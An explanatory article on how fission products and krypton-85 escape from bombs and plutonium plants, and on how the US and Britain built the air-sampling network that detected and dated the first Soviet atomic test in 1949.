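# Air sampling and krypton-85 monitoring of the Soviet nuclear programme, and whether AI training has comparable emissions

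## What do nuclear explosions and plutonium plants release into the air?

Nuclear explosions and plutonium plants release radioactive material into the air, and wind carries some of it across borders. From the late 1940s the United States and Britain collected this material to track Soviet progress on nuclear weapons. In September 1949 American weather aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test, which Moscow had meant to keep secret. British and American scientists also measured krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when a plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and used it to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Both methods depend on emissions, meaning anything physical that an activity releases and that people can measure from outside, such as particles, gas, heat, exhaust or electrical disturbance. A newer question is whether training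 large AI models produces emissions that are as hard to hide and as informative, and the nuclear record is the obvious comparison.

### Fission and radioactive decay

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus breaks into two lighter pieces and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. (The number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. Atoms of the same element with different totals are called isotopes.) The chain reaction lasts about a millionth of a second in a bomb and continues at a steady rate for months in a reactor.

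The lighter, mostly radioactive atoms that remain are the fission products. Nuclei rarely split into equal halves. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's public account of its wartime bomb project, divides the pieces into a light group, with mass numbers from about 83 to 115, and a heavy group, from about 127 to 154. Krypton-85 is in the light group, while iodine-131 and caesium-137 are in the heavy group. Glasstone and Dolan (1977), in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, count more than 300 isotopes of 36 elements among these pieces and the atoms they decay into.

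Half of any large batch of a radioactive isotope decays in a fixed time, called its half-life, although nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay. After a time *t*, the fraction left of an isotope with half-life *T* is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*). Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and krypton-85 one of about 10.7 years. From 1,000 units of each, about one unit of iodine and 986 units of krypton remain after 80 days, which is ten half-lives for the iodine.

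The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Units of radioactivity*, defines the becquerel as one decay per second and the curie as 37 billion decays per second, or 2.22 trillion per minute. Releases from whole plants are given in larger units, the terabecquerel (TBq), which is a trillion becquerels, and the megacurie (MCi), which is a million curies or 37,000 TBq. The people who checked filter papers for bomb debris measured much smaller amounts, in counts per minute, the number of decays a detector registers in a minute. A detector misses some decays, so the count is lower than the true activity.

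A few grams of krypton-85 can be more radioactive than several kilograms of plutonium-239, because krypton-85 atoms decay much sooner. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) lists the contents of used fuel that holds 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls that amount a "significant quantity", meaning the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. The fuel contains 7.6 kilograms of plutonium-239, with an activity of 17 TBq, and only 7.5 grams of krypton-85, with an activity of 110 TBq.

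### From uranium to separated plutonium

Plutonium for weapons comes from reactors. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with one atom of uranium-235 for about every 140 of uranium-238. Fission of the uranium-235 releases neutrons, and some uranium-238 nuclei absorb these and become uranium-239. According to Smyth, uranium-239 decays into neptunium-239 with a half-life of 23 minutes, and neptunium-239 decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.3 days. Since the neutrons come from fission, making plutonium also makes fission products, including the gas krypton-85, in the same piece of metal. Krypton-85 and plutonium build up together, so a measurement of the gas can be used to estimate the amount of plutonium.

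Plutonium makes up only a small fraction of the fuel. According to Schoeppner, a full load of fuel from North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon weighs 50 tonnes and contains 16 to 20 kilograms of plutonium. To extract 8 kilograms, an operator has to process 20 to 25 tonnes of fuel, along with all the fission products in it.

Fuel fresh from a reactor is too radioactive to process at once, so operators let it cool, storing it while the short-lived products decay. Smyth describes the length of the wait as a compromise between lower radiation and getting the plutonium early. Gerber (1996), in *The Plutonium Production Story at the Hanford Site*, shows how the wait lengthened at the plant in Washington state that made the plutonium for the first nuclear weapon test, in July 1945. Workers pushed the fuel, short uranium cylinders in sealed aluminium jackets, out of the back of the reactor into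 a basin of water. In the early years it waited between a few weeks and perhaps 50 days. By 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had decided on 90 to 125 days, to reduce the iodine-131 and other gases reaching the surrounding region, and by the early 1960s the average was 200 to 250 days.

Iodine-131's half-life implies that about one part in 2,400 is left after 90 days and about one part in 50,000 after 125 days. The longer wait decided on in 1950 therefore protects people nearby from iodine, but it barely reduces the krypton-85 released, because only about 2 percent of it decays in 125 days.

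The next step is reprocessing, in which the fuel is dissolved to extract the plutonium. Most plants now chop the fuel into pieces, dissolve it in nitric acid and draw the uranium and plutonium off into an organic solvent. Hanford first used a different method, in which the plutonium settled out of the solution with a carrier compound. Schoeppner judges that the choice of method has little effect on what escapes.

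The gases escape when workers dissolve the fuel, because until then the metal and its jacket hold nearly all of them in. According to an Idaho National Laboratory history of the reprocessing plant in Idaho, in the very early days a puff of radioactive iodine blew out of the stack each time workers dissolved fuel that had cooled only briefly. Managers timed the work for winds that would dilute the iodine and carry it away from towns, and they moved construction workers out of the area. The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project calculated Hanford's iodine-131 releases for 1944 to 1947 from the day-to-day operation of its two separation plants, which released the iodine through their ventilation stacks.

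### Dust from a bomb, gas from a plant

A bomb test releases almost everything at once. Glasstone and Dolan estimate that each kiloton of fission energy (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) produces roughly two ounces (57 grams) of fission products. One minute after a one-kiloton explosion, these have an activity of nearly 30 billion curies. After a day, the rate of beta decay, the most common kind among fission products, has dropped by a factor of about 2,000, but the remaining activity is still considerable.

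The heat of a nuclear explosion vaporises the fission products and the bomb casing. As the fireball cools, the vapours condense on soil and other particles, or with one another, and form small radioactive grains. The larger grains fall within a day. The finest are invisible, stay up much longer and settle thinly over a large part of the earth. These are the grains an aircraft can encounter thousands of kilometres from the explosion.

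Krypton and xenon do not condense but remain gases until they decay into rubidium and caesium, which attach to the small particles still in the cloud. Distant debris is therefore richer in rubidium, caesium and their decay products than debris near the explosion, an effect called fractionation. An analyst has to allow for this when using a filter paper from far downwind to work out what the bomb produced.

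The dust is easy to catch with a filter. CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring* describes the network of stations built to check the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The stations force air through a filter that retains more than 85 percent of the particles reaching it, and a detector then measures the radiation from the filter.

Plutonium production, by contrast, goes on for years. Most of the fission products stay in the plant as waste, and only gas leaves the stack in large quantities. The figures below, which Schoeppner takes from a 1999 study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, are for fuel that contains 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium and has cooled for a year. They assume routine operation with filters on the exhaust.

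| Isotope | Activity in the fuel (becquerels) | Share released to the air | Activity released (becquerels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton-85 | 110 trillion | 100% | 110 trillion |
| Tritium (radioactive hydrogen) | 4.3 trillion | 30% | 1.3 trillion |
| Iodine-129 | 13 million | 8% | 1 million |
| Caesium-137 | 1,000 trillion | 0.0000003% | 3 million |
| Strontium-90 | 890 trillion | 0.00000009% | 0.8 million |
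| Plutonium-239 | 17 trillion | 0.000009% | 1.6 million |

Measured by activity, the fuel holds nine times as much caesium-137 as krypton-85, yet the krypton release is more than 30 million times larger than the caesium release. Plants of the 1940s had poorer filters than the table assumes, as the puffs of iodine in Idaho show, so they released more of the other substances. The krypton release was 100 percent from the start, so poorer filters could not increase it.

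Krypton is a chemically inert noble gas. It does not stick to dust, and it passes through filter paper as ordinary air does. To collect it, a laboratory dries an air sample and pumps it through charcoal at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The krypton sticks to the cold charcoal and is released when the charcoal is warmed. All the isotopes of krypton together make up only about one part per million of air, so the samples must be large. Schoeppner gives 200 litres as the minimum for current systems, and German government laboratories used about 10,000 litres for better accuracy.

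### Dates and totals

A bomb makes its fission products all at once, in proportions that physicists can calculate beforehand. Each isotope then decays at its own rate. A chemist might extract two products from a filter paper, one with a half-life of eight days and the other with a half-life of decades. The ratio of the first to the second halves about every eight days, so if it is a quarter of its starting value, the explosion happened about 16 days ago. Other pairs of products give further dates, and the chemist can trust the dates more if they agree.

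This works only while enough of the short-lived product is left, and the debris as a whole fades quickly. Glasstone and Dolan's rule of thumb is that its radiation dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the rate is 100 at one hour, it is 10 at seven hours, 1 at about two days and 0.1 at about two weeks. The rule is accurate to within 25 percent for the first two weeks and to within a factor of two for about six months.

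Fission products form in reactor fuel for as long as the reactor runs, so, unlike those from an explosion, they have no single date of origin. The short-lived ones soon decay as fast as they form, while the long-lived ones keep accumulating. The proportions used to date an explosion therefore also help distinguish bomb debris from reactor waste.

Krypton-85 accumulates in the air, so it can be used to estimate total releases, but it decays too slowly to date them to within days. It does not react with anything in the air and rain does not wash it out. Collon, Kutschera and Lu note in *Tracing Noble Gas Radionuclides in the Environment* that almost all krypton stays in the atmosphere. Decay removes only about 6 percent of the krypton-85 each year, so the air at any moment contains most of what the world's plants released over the previous ten years. Multiplying the measured concentration by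 the volume of the atmosphere and correcting for decay gives the total released. That total covers all countries, so estimating one country's releases requires subtracting the others'.

### Background and wind

Background is the signal already present from all other sources, and a new source must rise above it to be detected. Filter papers have a natural background because uranium and thorium in the ground produce radon, whose radioactive decay products attach to dust, and because cosmic rays create more radioactive atoms in the atmosphere. Krypton-85 had almost no background at first, since practically all of it comes from human activity. Collon and colleagues estimate that its concentration rose a millionfold from the early 1950s to the early 2000s, reaching about 1 becquerel per cubic metre of air, with levels up to about 20 percent higher in the northern hemisphere, where most of the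 plants are.

Wind carries a release to the observer and dilutes it on the way. In the middle latitudes it blows mostly from west to east at around 10 metres per second, which takes air around the globe in a few weeks. This air mixes with air in the tropics in one to two months and with air in the other hemisphere in about a year. A release spreads through the lowest kilometre or two of the atmosphere in a day or two and reaches higher altitudes in about a week. CTBTO's *Noble gas detection system reaches maturity* reports that a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from North Korea's October 2006 underground nuclear test two weeks later.

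The krypton-85 released in making one bomb's worth of plutonium is too dilute to measure once it has mixed with the world's air. The atmosphere would fill about 4 billion billion cubic metres at sea-level pressure, so the 110 TBq in the table, spread evenly, would come to less than 0.00003 becquerels per cubic metre. The counting method that Schoeppner describes can detect concentrations only down to between 0.001 and 0.01 becquerels per cubic metre. An observer can either take samples near the plant, while the plume is still compact, or measure the accumulated release of a programme that has made plutonium for dozens or hundreds of bombs.

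The German radiation protection office's measurements at Freiburg show both kinds of signal. The baseline rose for decades as krypton-85 accumulated, with short peaks above it on days when the wind came from reprocessing plants such as La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain. A sample without a peak is only weak evidence that no plant was releasing krypton-85, because the wind may have been blowing from another direction.

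British and American intelligence services worked together on the Soviet programme from 1945, first to confirm that it existed and then to measure it. They wanted to learn from air samples whether the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and how much plutonium it was making.

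## Why was a detection system ready before the first Soviet test?

The United States first searched the air for signs of a foreign bomb programme during the Second World War, when its target was Germany. In the autumn of 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, gave the physicist Luis Alvarez one week to find a way of telling whether the Germans were operating nuclear reactors. According to SIPRI (2018), the Stockholm peace research institute, Alvarez chose to look for xenon-133, which any reactor produces in large amounts and which, like krypton, escapes as a gas. Its half-life is only 5.2 days, so none occurs naturally in the air, and finding some would point to a reactor operating in the previous few weeks.

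Alvarez's apparatus trapped the xenon on charcoal, as laboratories later did with krypton, but the charcoal also caught natural radon. After the flight, a laboratory drove both gases off and passed them through charcoal at the temperature of ice, which trapped the radon. The xenon went on to charcoal at the temperature of dry ice, which held it for counting. In the autumn of 1944 a few A-26 bombers carried the equipment over suspected German sites and found no xenon-133. The US Department of Energy's *Luis Alvarez and the Manhattan Project* explains that the German programme had largely stalled, so there was nothing to find. The Americans did not know that at the time, and they would also have found no xenon if the aircraft had missed a plume.

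The idea of catching bomb dust came shortly after the first American nuclear test in July 1945. Two Manhattan Project scientists, Anthony Turkevitch and John Magee, read the Royal Society's 1888 report on the Krakatoa eruption as a guide to how far dust from a nuclear explosion might travel. Starting that August, a B-29 bomber with a paper filter in its bomb bay made five flights over the western United States. The filter picked up weak artificial radioactivity, but the route ran near the Hanford plutonium plant, so nobody could tell whether the radioactivity came from a bomb. After the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, aircraft caught debris thousands of miles away, but too little for chemists to analyse.

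### The decisions of 1947

For more than a year after the war, no American agency was responsible for watching for foreign tests. *The Detection of Joe 1*, by Northrup and Rock, two members of the office that eventually did this work, tells the story. In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the director of central intelligence, proposed to Groves that his agency coordinate the monitoring. Groves replied at the end of December that suitable instruments were feasible but needed development, and that a military agency should take charge. The following March, Vandenberg asked the armed services and the new Atomic Energy Commission to join a committee to draw up a plan.

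Lewis Strauss, a former banker and wartime aide in the Navy Department, joined the Commission in 1947 and soon asked what the military was doing to detect a Soviet test. In April he wrote that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to discover one. In June Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, Vandenberg's successor, estimated that a working system would take two years. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006), Strauss then went to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who assumed that someone was already monitoring but learned after a few telephone calls that no one was. Strauss warned that if the services refused the task, the Commission would have to buy its own aircraft, and Congress would learn from the funding request that there had been no monitoring.

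Forrestal passed the matter to General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff. On 16 September 1947 Eisenhower made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Two days later they became the US Air Force. They already had squadrons of B-29s flying long weather patrols, and Eisenhower told them to use existing people and equipment as far as possible. Northrup and Rock point out that he didn't give the programme any money or priority.

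AFOAT-1, the office that ran the programme, had its staff and task from December 1947 but took that name only in the summer of 1948. According to the US Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948), Major General Albert Hegenberger received the task of organising the programme on 14 December 1947, and his section was called AFMSW-1. SIPRI dates the change of name to July 1948, when the office took on running a network as well as research. The change explains why sources give different starting dates. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three Navy scientists who worked on detection, gives December 1947. Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]* gives August 1948, although Burr (2009) places the office's origin in late 1947.

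### Could anyone catch the debris?

Vandenberg's committee had concluded that sensitive enough instruments already existed or could soon be built. It proposed using sound and earth tremors to locate an explosion, aircraft to collect the debris, and chemical analysis to show that the debris came from a bomb.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime design of the bomb at Los Alamos, disagreed. In December 1947 an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that the techniques and instruments were even potentially available. Oppenheimer worried most about a bomb exploded high in the air. The cloud would contain no soil for the vapour to condense on, so he expected the debris particles to be too few and too small to detect. Such a burst would also cause no earthquake, and its sound might carry only a few hundred miles.

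Early in March 1948 the Air Force convened its scientists and leading people from the Atomic Energy Commission. They agreed that only the seismic method had promise, and only for explosions on the ground. But a year earlier, Friedman and colleagues write, scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington had set aside acoustic and seismic methods and concentrated on radioactivity.

Frederick Henriques attended the March meeting as chief scientist of Tracerlab, a two-year-old Boston company that made radiation detectors. Tracerlab had joined the programme by chance, after one of its engineers, repairing equipment at an Army laboratory in January, heard that the Army was about to buy many detectors for a secret purpose. The company then talked its way into supplying and staffing them.

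After the meeting Henriques sat up most of the night calculating what happens to a bomb's vaporised remains as they cool. He concluded that "this stuff has got to condense of itself and form particles", and that these would be large enough to collect even if the bomb exploded high above the ground. The next day Edward Teller, one of the Commission's leading theorists, and Roderick Spence of Los Alamos looked over the figures and found them promising.

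### The Sandstone tests

The United States exploded three bombs at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific in April and May 1948 to test new weapon designs. The Air Force used this series, Operation Sandstone, to test every detection method it could prepare in time, in an exercise called Operation Fitzwilliam.

Preparation was hurried and short of money. Joint Task Force Seven, which ran the tests, was asked in January for $1.5 million from its own funds, and Northrup and Rock credit Strauss with arranging a loan of leftover Manhattan Project money. Much of the radiation equipment arrived too late to be calibrated properly, and its operators had a two-week course from Tracerlab. The greatest range at which each method worked is listed below, with the first three figures taken from the Air Force's report and the others from SIPRI.

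| Method | Greatest range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seismographs | 500 miles (800 km) | Could not tell an explosion from a small earthquake |
| Radiation counters on the ground | 600 miles (970 km) | Too little debris at ground level farther away |
| Acoustic instruments | 1,000 to 1,700 miles (1,600 to 2,700 km) | Poor knowledge of how sound travels in the upper air |
| Blowers and filters on the ground | 2,000 miles (3,200 km) | Range too short for much of the Soviet interior |
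| Rainwater | 9,000 miles (14,500 km) | Needed rain while the debris was overhead |
| Filters on aircraft | 12,000 miles (19,300 km) | Aircraft had to cross the debris |

Seismographs, the favoured method in March, had the shortest range. The signals they recorded had travelled at the speed of waves in water, so the ocean had helped carry them. The Air Force concluded that existing seismographs could not detect a distant air burst but should be useful for explosions underground or under water.

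Aircraft filters caught bomb debris almost halfway round the earth from its origin, which is about as far away as it can get. A filter concentrates the dust from a large volume of air, and the Air Force rated this method about a thousand times more sensitive than measuring the cloud's radiation directly. Filters also gave chemists material to analyse, and only analysis could prove that a rise in radioactivity came from a bomb. Tracerlab pressed the filter papers against X-ray film, which darkened wherever a radioactive grain lay, then cut the matching spots from the paper and dissolved the paper around the grains. Under a microscope, some grains were tiny, perfect metal spheres, as expected of vapour that had condensed into droplets.

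The spheres supported Henriques's view, but they were only indirect evidence about high bursts, because all three bombs exploded near the ground and their clouds were full of vaporised soil. The exercise was also easier than detecting a Soviet test, which would require continuous patrols. Here the Air Force knew when and where each bomb would explode, and its meteorologists could direct aircraft towards the cloud's predicted path.

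### The network of 1949

Fitzwilliam ended on 6 June 1948, and the Air Force left most of the equipment where it was. It moved only two of the 25 ground stations to the Atlantic, because westerly winds would carry Soviet debris over the Pacific, where the stations already stood. AFOAT-1 ran the Interim Surveillance Research Net, using weather squadrons in Alaska, California, Guam and Bermuda. From April 1949 one squadron flew two missions a day from Eielson Air Force Base near Fairbanks, Alaska. One mission flew to the North Pole and back, and the other flew to Yokota in Japan and returned the next day. British aircraft covered the other side of the Soviet Union from Scotland, Northern Ireland and Gibraltar.

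Each American aircraft carried 9-by-22-inch (23-by-56-centimetre) filter papers in a holder on the outside. The crew, who had not been told what the paper was for, depressurised the aircraft every three hours on the long flights to put in a new sheet.

Technicians measured the filter papers' radioactivity after the aircraft landed. Much of the natural radioactivity on a filter fades within hours, and at Sandstone a count begun four hours after collection had usually been enough to distinguish it from fission products. After Sandstone, AFOAT-1 set the alert threshold at 100 counts per minute for aircraft filters and 300 for ground filters. On 1 August 1949, after a year's experience, the office lowered the aircraft threshold to 50.

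A lower threshold catches fainter debris but brings more false alarms, and AFOAT-1 had already had many. By the start of September 1949 it had investigated 111 alerts and attributed them to volcanic eruptions, earthquakes or ordinary swings in background. Some puzzling readings came from several B-29s that were still contaminated after flying close to the test clouds at Eniwetok. Doubtful filter papers went to Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, California, and the false alarms gave its chemists practice in separating several fission products and checking whether they all dated from the same moment. Alert 112, on 3 September, began with a paper reading 85 counts per minute, too low for the old threshold, though a second paper from the same flight read 153.

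The Navy also built a much cheaper system. Early in 1948, scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory noticed that a radiation detector on their roof counted faster when it rained, because rain washes radioactive dust out of the air. Luther Lockhart, one of the laboratory's chemists, studied how workers cleaned the water at Washington's reservoir. They added aluminium sulphate, which formed flakes that sank and took suspended matter with them. In June, Lockhart tried this in the Virgin Islands, where people stored rainwater in concrete cisterns. Treating 2,500 gallons (9,500 litres) of water left five gallons of sediment, in which the laboratory found yttrium-91 and two isotopes of cerium in the proportions expected from the Sandstone tests.

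The laboratory's own roof was unsuitable for collecting rain because it had absorbed fallout from earlier American tests. Even after the laboratory had it scrubbed, the next rain washed high levels of fission products off it. The Navy therefore bought new corrugated aluminium roofs of 1,000 square feet (93 square metres) each and set them up in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, with gutters running to a tank. If a radioactive cloud passed over Kodiak in dry weather, the staff could wash the roof and collect the dust. The system was ready by April 1949, and the Kodiak samples contained no fission products until the September rains brought down debris from the first Soviet test.

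### The fight over money

AFOAT-1 asked for much more money than the Navy, but its request covered a broader programme. Friedman and colleagues contrast the $80,000 the Navy wanted for its rainwater network with the $32 million AFOAT-1 wanted to fly filters on B-29s. Northrup and Rock put AFOAT-1's request at $30 million for the financial year 1949 and describe it as a research and development programme that included acoustic detection.

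The request went to the Defense Department's Research and Development Board, where Oppenheimer chaired the committee on atomic energy. The committee approved the work on debris detection, which Oppenheimer had doubted before Sandstone, and studies of how to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. It rejected the rest, saying that acoustic techniques had shown little promise at long range and gave ambiguous results. AFOAT-1 asked for a review and lost. Its $30 million was cut to $12 million and then to $6 million.

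The committee had a good case based on the Sandstone figures. But debris alone shows only roughly where a bomb went off, and weak acoustic signals later helped determine the place and time of the first Soviet test.

The dispute was still unresolved when the debris arrived. A panel set up that spring had recommended a 1950 budget $1.7 million below what AFOAT-1 had already committed, and by 16 September 1949 the Board had ordered a halt to further spending. By then, laboratories were analysing hundreds of radioactive filter papers. The Board's chairman, Karl Compton, agreed to reverse the order.

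### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

Anyone who believed the official forecasts could reasonably have thought the network premature. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these forecasts through the files of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought a bomb was doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. From July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Hillenkoetter sent President Truman the same dates that month in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, calling the earlier date only "remotely possible". The office repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

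It repeated the 1953 date again on 20 September 1949. By then AFOAT-1 had had radioactive filter papers for 17 days, and Truman's announcement was three days away. Burr attributes this to the office's analysts having very little to do with scientific intelligence. On 25 October the CIA replaced the paper with a revised *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), which put the explosion down to the top priority Moscow had given the programme.

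The error came from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich ores outside the Soviet Union, some of them more than 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and concluded that a shortage would hold the programme back. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals. Arneson (1949), commenting on a CIA estimate, still expected the shortage to make the Soviets more willing to leave fuel in their reactors for longer, despite the risk, to extract more plutonium from it.

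The CIA had evidence to the contrary. A chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed some of it going to a uranium works near Moscow. From these quantities, analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the reserves they had estimated, about 2,700 tons, would have run out in less than four years. The analysts kept their reserve estimate and discounted the calcium evidence. After the test, Willard Machle, who headed the CIA's scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant estimates of uranium supply based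 on geology.

Analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, the stage the United States had reached in December 1942. They added the time the Americans had then needed to build a bomb, which gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet one. Steury objects that the Soviets had advantages the Americans had lacked: published information, espionage, German scientists, and the certainty that a bomb would work. The office also gave the subject little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

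Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the forecast was off by only "a few months". The test came about ten months before mid-1950, the earliest date in the forecast, and nearly four years before the date the CIA had called most probable.

AFOAT-1's filters could not have corrected the forecast, because a bomb puts no fission products into the air until it explodes. Clean filter papers in the summer of 1949 were therefore no indication of how close the Soviet Union was to a test. Predicting a test requires evidence of the preparations, and Burr describes two later cases in which the outcome depended on such evidence. In 1964, satellite photographs of the Chinese test site allowed the United States to announce China's first test several weeks before it happened. In May 1998, American seismic stations recorded India's nuclear tests as they took place, but the CIA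 had missed the preparations, so Washington could not warn India against testing.

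## How was the first Soviet test detected?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, which the Americans called Joe-1, at 7 a.m. local time on 29 August 1949. The bomb stood on a tower at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, and westerly winds carried its cloud across Siberia and over the Pacific. On 3 September, a B-29 weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska flew through some of the debris east of the Kamchatka Peninsula, at 18,000 feet (5,500 metres).

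*To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009) names the pilot as Lieutenant Robert Johnson. The crews called the filter holder the "bug-catcher" and had to change its papers in air at about −60°F (−51°C). After the landing in Alaska, technicians measured 85 counts per minute from a paper that had spent three hours in the airstream and 153 from its companion. This detection was Alert 112. Invention & Technology puts the flight's reading at four times the alert level, but 153 is about three times the threshold of 50.

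According to Northrup and Rock's account of the holiday weekend that followed, the more radioactive paper took three days to reach Tracerlab in California. Meanwhile, technicians in Alaska measured the other paper every half hour and reported the results to AFOAT-1's data centre in Washington. Radon's decay products lose most of their radioactivity within hours, whereas five-day-old bomb debris loses only about a fifth in the next day. As the staff plotted the readings, they became more and more certain that the paper held fresh fission products, but they still found a bomb hard to believe. A chart left in the room from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

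To decide where to look next, the staff needed to know whether the aircraft had met the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud. They scheduled a flight from Alaska to Hawaii for Sunday and another from California to Alaska for Monday, to cross the drifting air in two places. Both picked up debris. On Monday evening the staff got a much stronger reading, about 1,000 counts per minute, from an aircraft out of Guam flying at 10,000 feet (3,000 metres). The first filter papers had caught only a thin part of the cloud. Aircraft made 92 special flights between 3 and 16 September, searching the air from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute.

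Tracerlab telephoned at 3:30 a.m. on Wednesday 7 September to report barium and cerium on the filter paper, and called again before 9 a.m. to report molybdenum. According to Gordin, the amounts were far too large for any natural event to explain. The next day William Webster, who handled atomic energy for the Secretary of Defense, decided that the source might be a Soviet bomb and called the Atomic Energy Commission.

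The CIA was more cautious. Hillenkoetter's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, lists four possible causes of the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano in Asia or the islands north of Japan, gases from the Hanford plutonium plant that had drifted west and then back east, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet bomb plant. Hillenkoetter added that a volcano in the northern Japanese islands had been active on 2 September. But Tracerlab had identified radioactive barium and molybdenum two days before the report, and volcanoes don't produce either.

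### British flights and rainwater

By then the debris had crossed North America and was over the Atlantic. Truman agreed to let the British know. On 10 September, Gordin writes, officials in Washington hurried Alex Longair, an assistant scientific attaché at the British Embassy, into a telex room to contact London. According to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, an urgent telephone call woke Michael Perrin, one of the heads of the British atomic programme, and brought him to the communications room of the US Embassy in London, where his counterpart at the Pentagon asked for a Royal Air Force flight. The call interrupted a British investigation into allegations that Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist at the country's atomic research centre, had spied for the Soviet Union.

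The Americans told the British that the radioactive air was about to pass north of Scotland, and that each cubic foot would contain enough debris to produce about a quarter of a decay per minute, or about 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre. A filter that caught all the dust in 4,000 cubic feet (113 cubic metres) of this air would collect enough debris to produce 1,000 decays per minute.

The warning mattered because, as Burr notes, the next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the cloud. Special flights collected debris on two established routes, Bismuth and Nocturnal. The most radioactive British filters held roughly 20 times as much activity as British flights of the same length, at similar heights, had collected from any of the Sandstone tests. Britain analysed its own samples and reached the same conclusion as the Americans.

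The Navy's rainwater stations supplied further samples. Friedman and colleagues recall that the Air Force warned them of a possible test in mid-August, but no test had taken place and their equipment detected nothing. In September, the gamma-ray detector on Kodiak Island gave strong signals as rain fell between the 6th and 12th and again between the 13th and 17th. An air monitor in Washington responded on 10 September, and the staff collected the next rain on the 13th.

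The Kodiak staff used aluminium sulphate to settle the dust out of the rainwater, and special flights took the sediment to Washington. Each of the main fission products in the sediment gave tens of thousands of counts per minute. When the Air Force sent the Navy a piece of filter paper that gave only a few counts per minute, the chemists did not think it was worth interrupting their work on the rainwater.

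Historians disagree about how much the rainwater mattered. Burr calls it critically important to the scientific consensus, while Gordin writes that AFOAT-1 relied on its own filters and on Tracerlab, and merely appended the Navy's and the British results. AFOAT-1 already had hundreds of radioactive filters, so it hardly needed the rainwater to show that something had exploded. But the rainwater samples were large enough for chemists to extract plutonium from them later, and they provided evidence independent of the aircraft and Tracerlab.

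Jack Healy, who worked on radiation safety at Hanford, also detected debris from the Soviet test by accident. He kept air filters on nearby Rattlesnake Mountain to study how the plant's contamination varied with height. According to IFLScience's *The Green Run*, he noticed unusual readings in early September, and their rapid decay suggested to him that somebody had recently tested a bomb.

### Dating the explosion

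Tracerlab's chemists dated the debris from the ratio of two isotopes on a filter, which is the same however much debris the filter catches. The amount of one isotope was not enough to give the age, because nobody knew how much debris the filter had caught. The chemists called the date they calculated a "radioactive birthday".

The activity of each isotope falls exponentially, at a rate set by its decay constant λ, which is 0.693 divided by the half-life. Dividing the activity of one isotope by that of another gives the ratio *R* after a time *t*:

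R(t) = R(0) exp[−(λ₁ − λ₂)t]

Here *R*(0) is the ratio at the moment of the explosion. Solving for the age gives

t = ln[R(0)/R(t)] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Barium-140 has a half-life of about 12.8 days and zirconium-95 about 64 days, so their decay constants are 0.0542 and 0.0108 per day. The ratio of barium to zirconium falls at the difference between these rates, 0.0433 per day, and so halves every 16 days.

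Suppose for simplicity that fission produces equal numbers of barium-140 and zirconium-95 atoms. The barium atoms decay five times as fast, so the ratio of barium activity to zirconium activity starts at 5. It then halves every 16 days. A chemist who measures a ratio of 3.24 on 8 September can calculate that the explosion happened 10 days earlier, on 29 August.

A 10 percent error in the chemist's measurement shifts the calculated date of the explosion by a little over two days. A result that is 10 percent too low gives an age of 12.4 days and a date of 26 August, while one that is 10 percent too high gives an age of 7.8 days and a date of 31 August.

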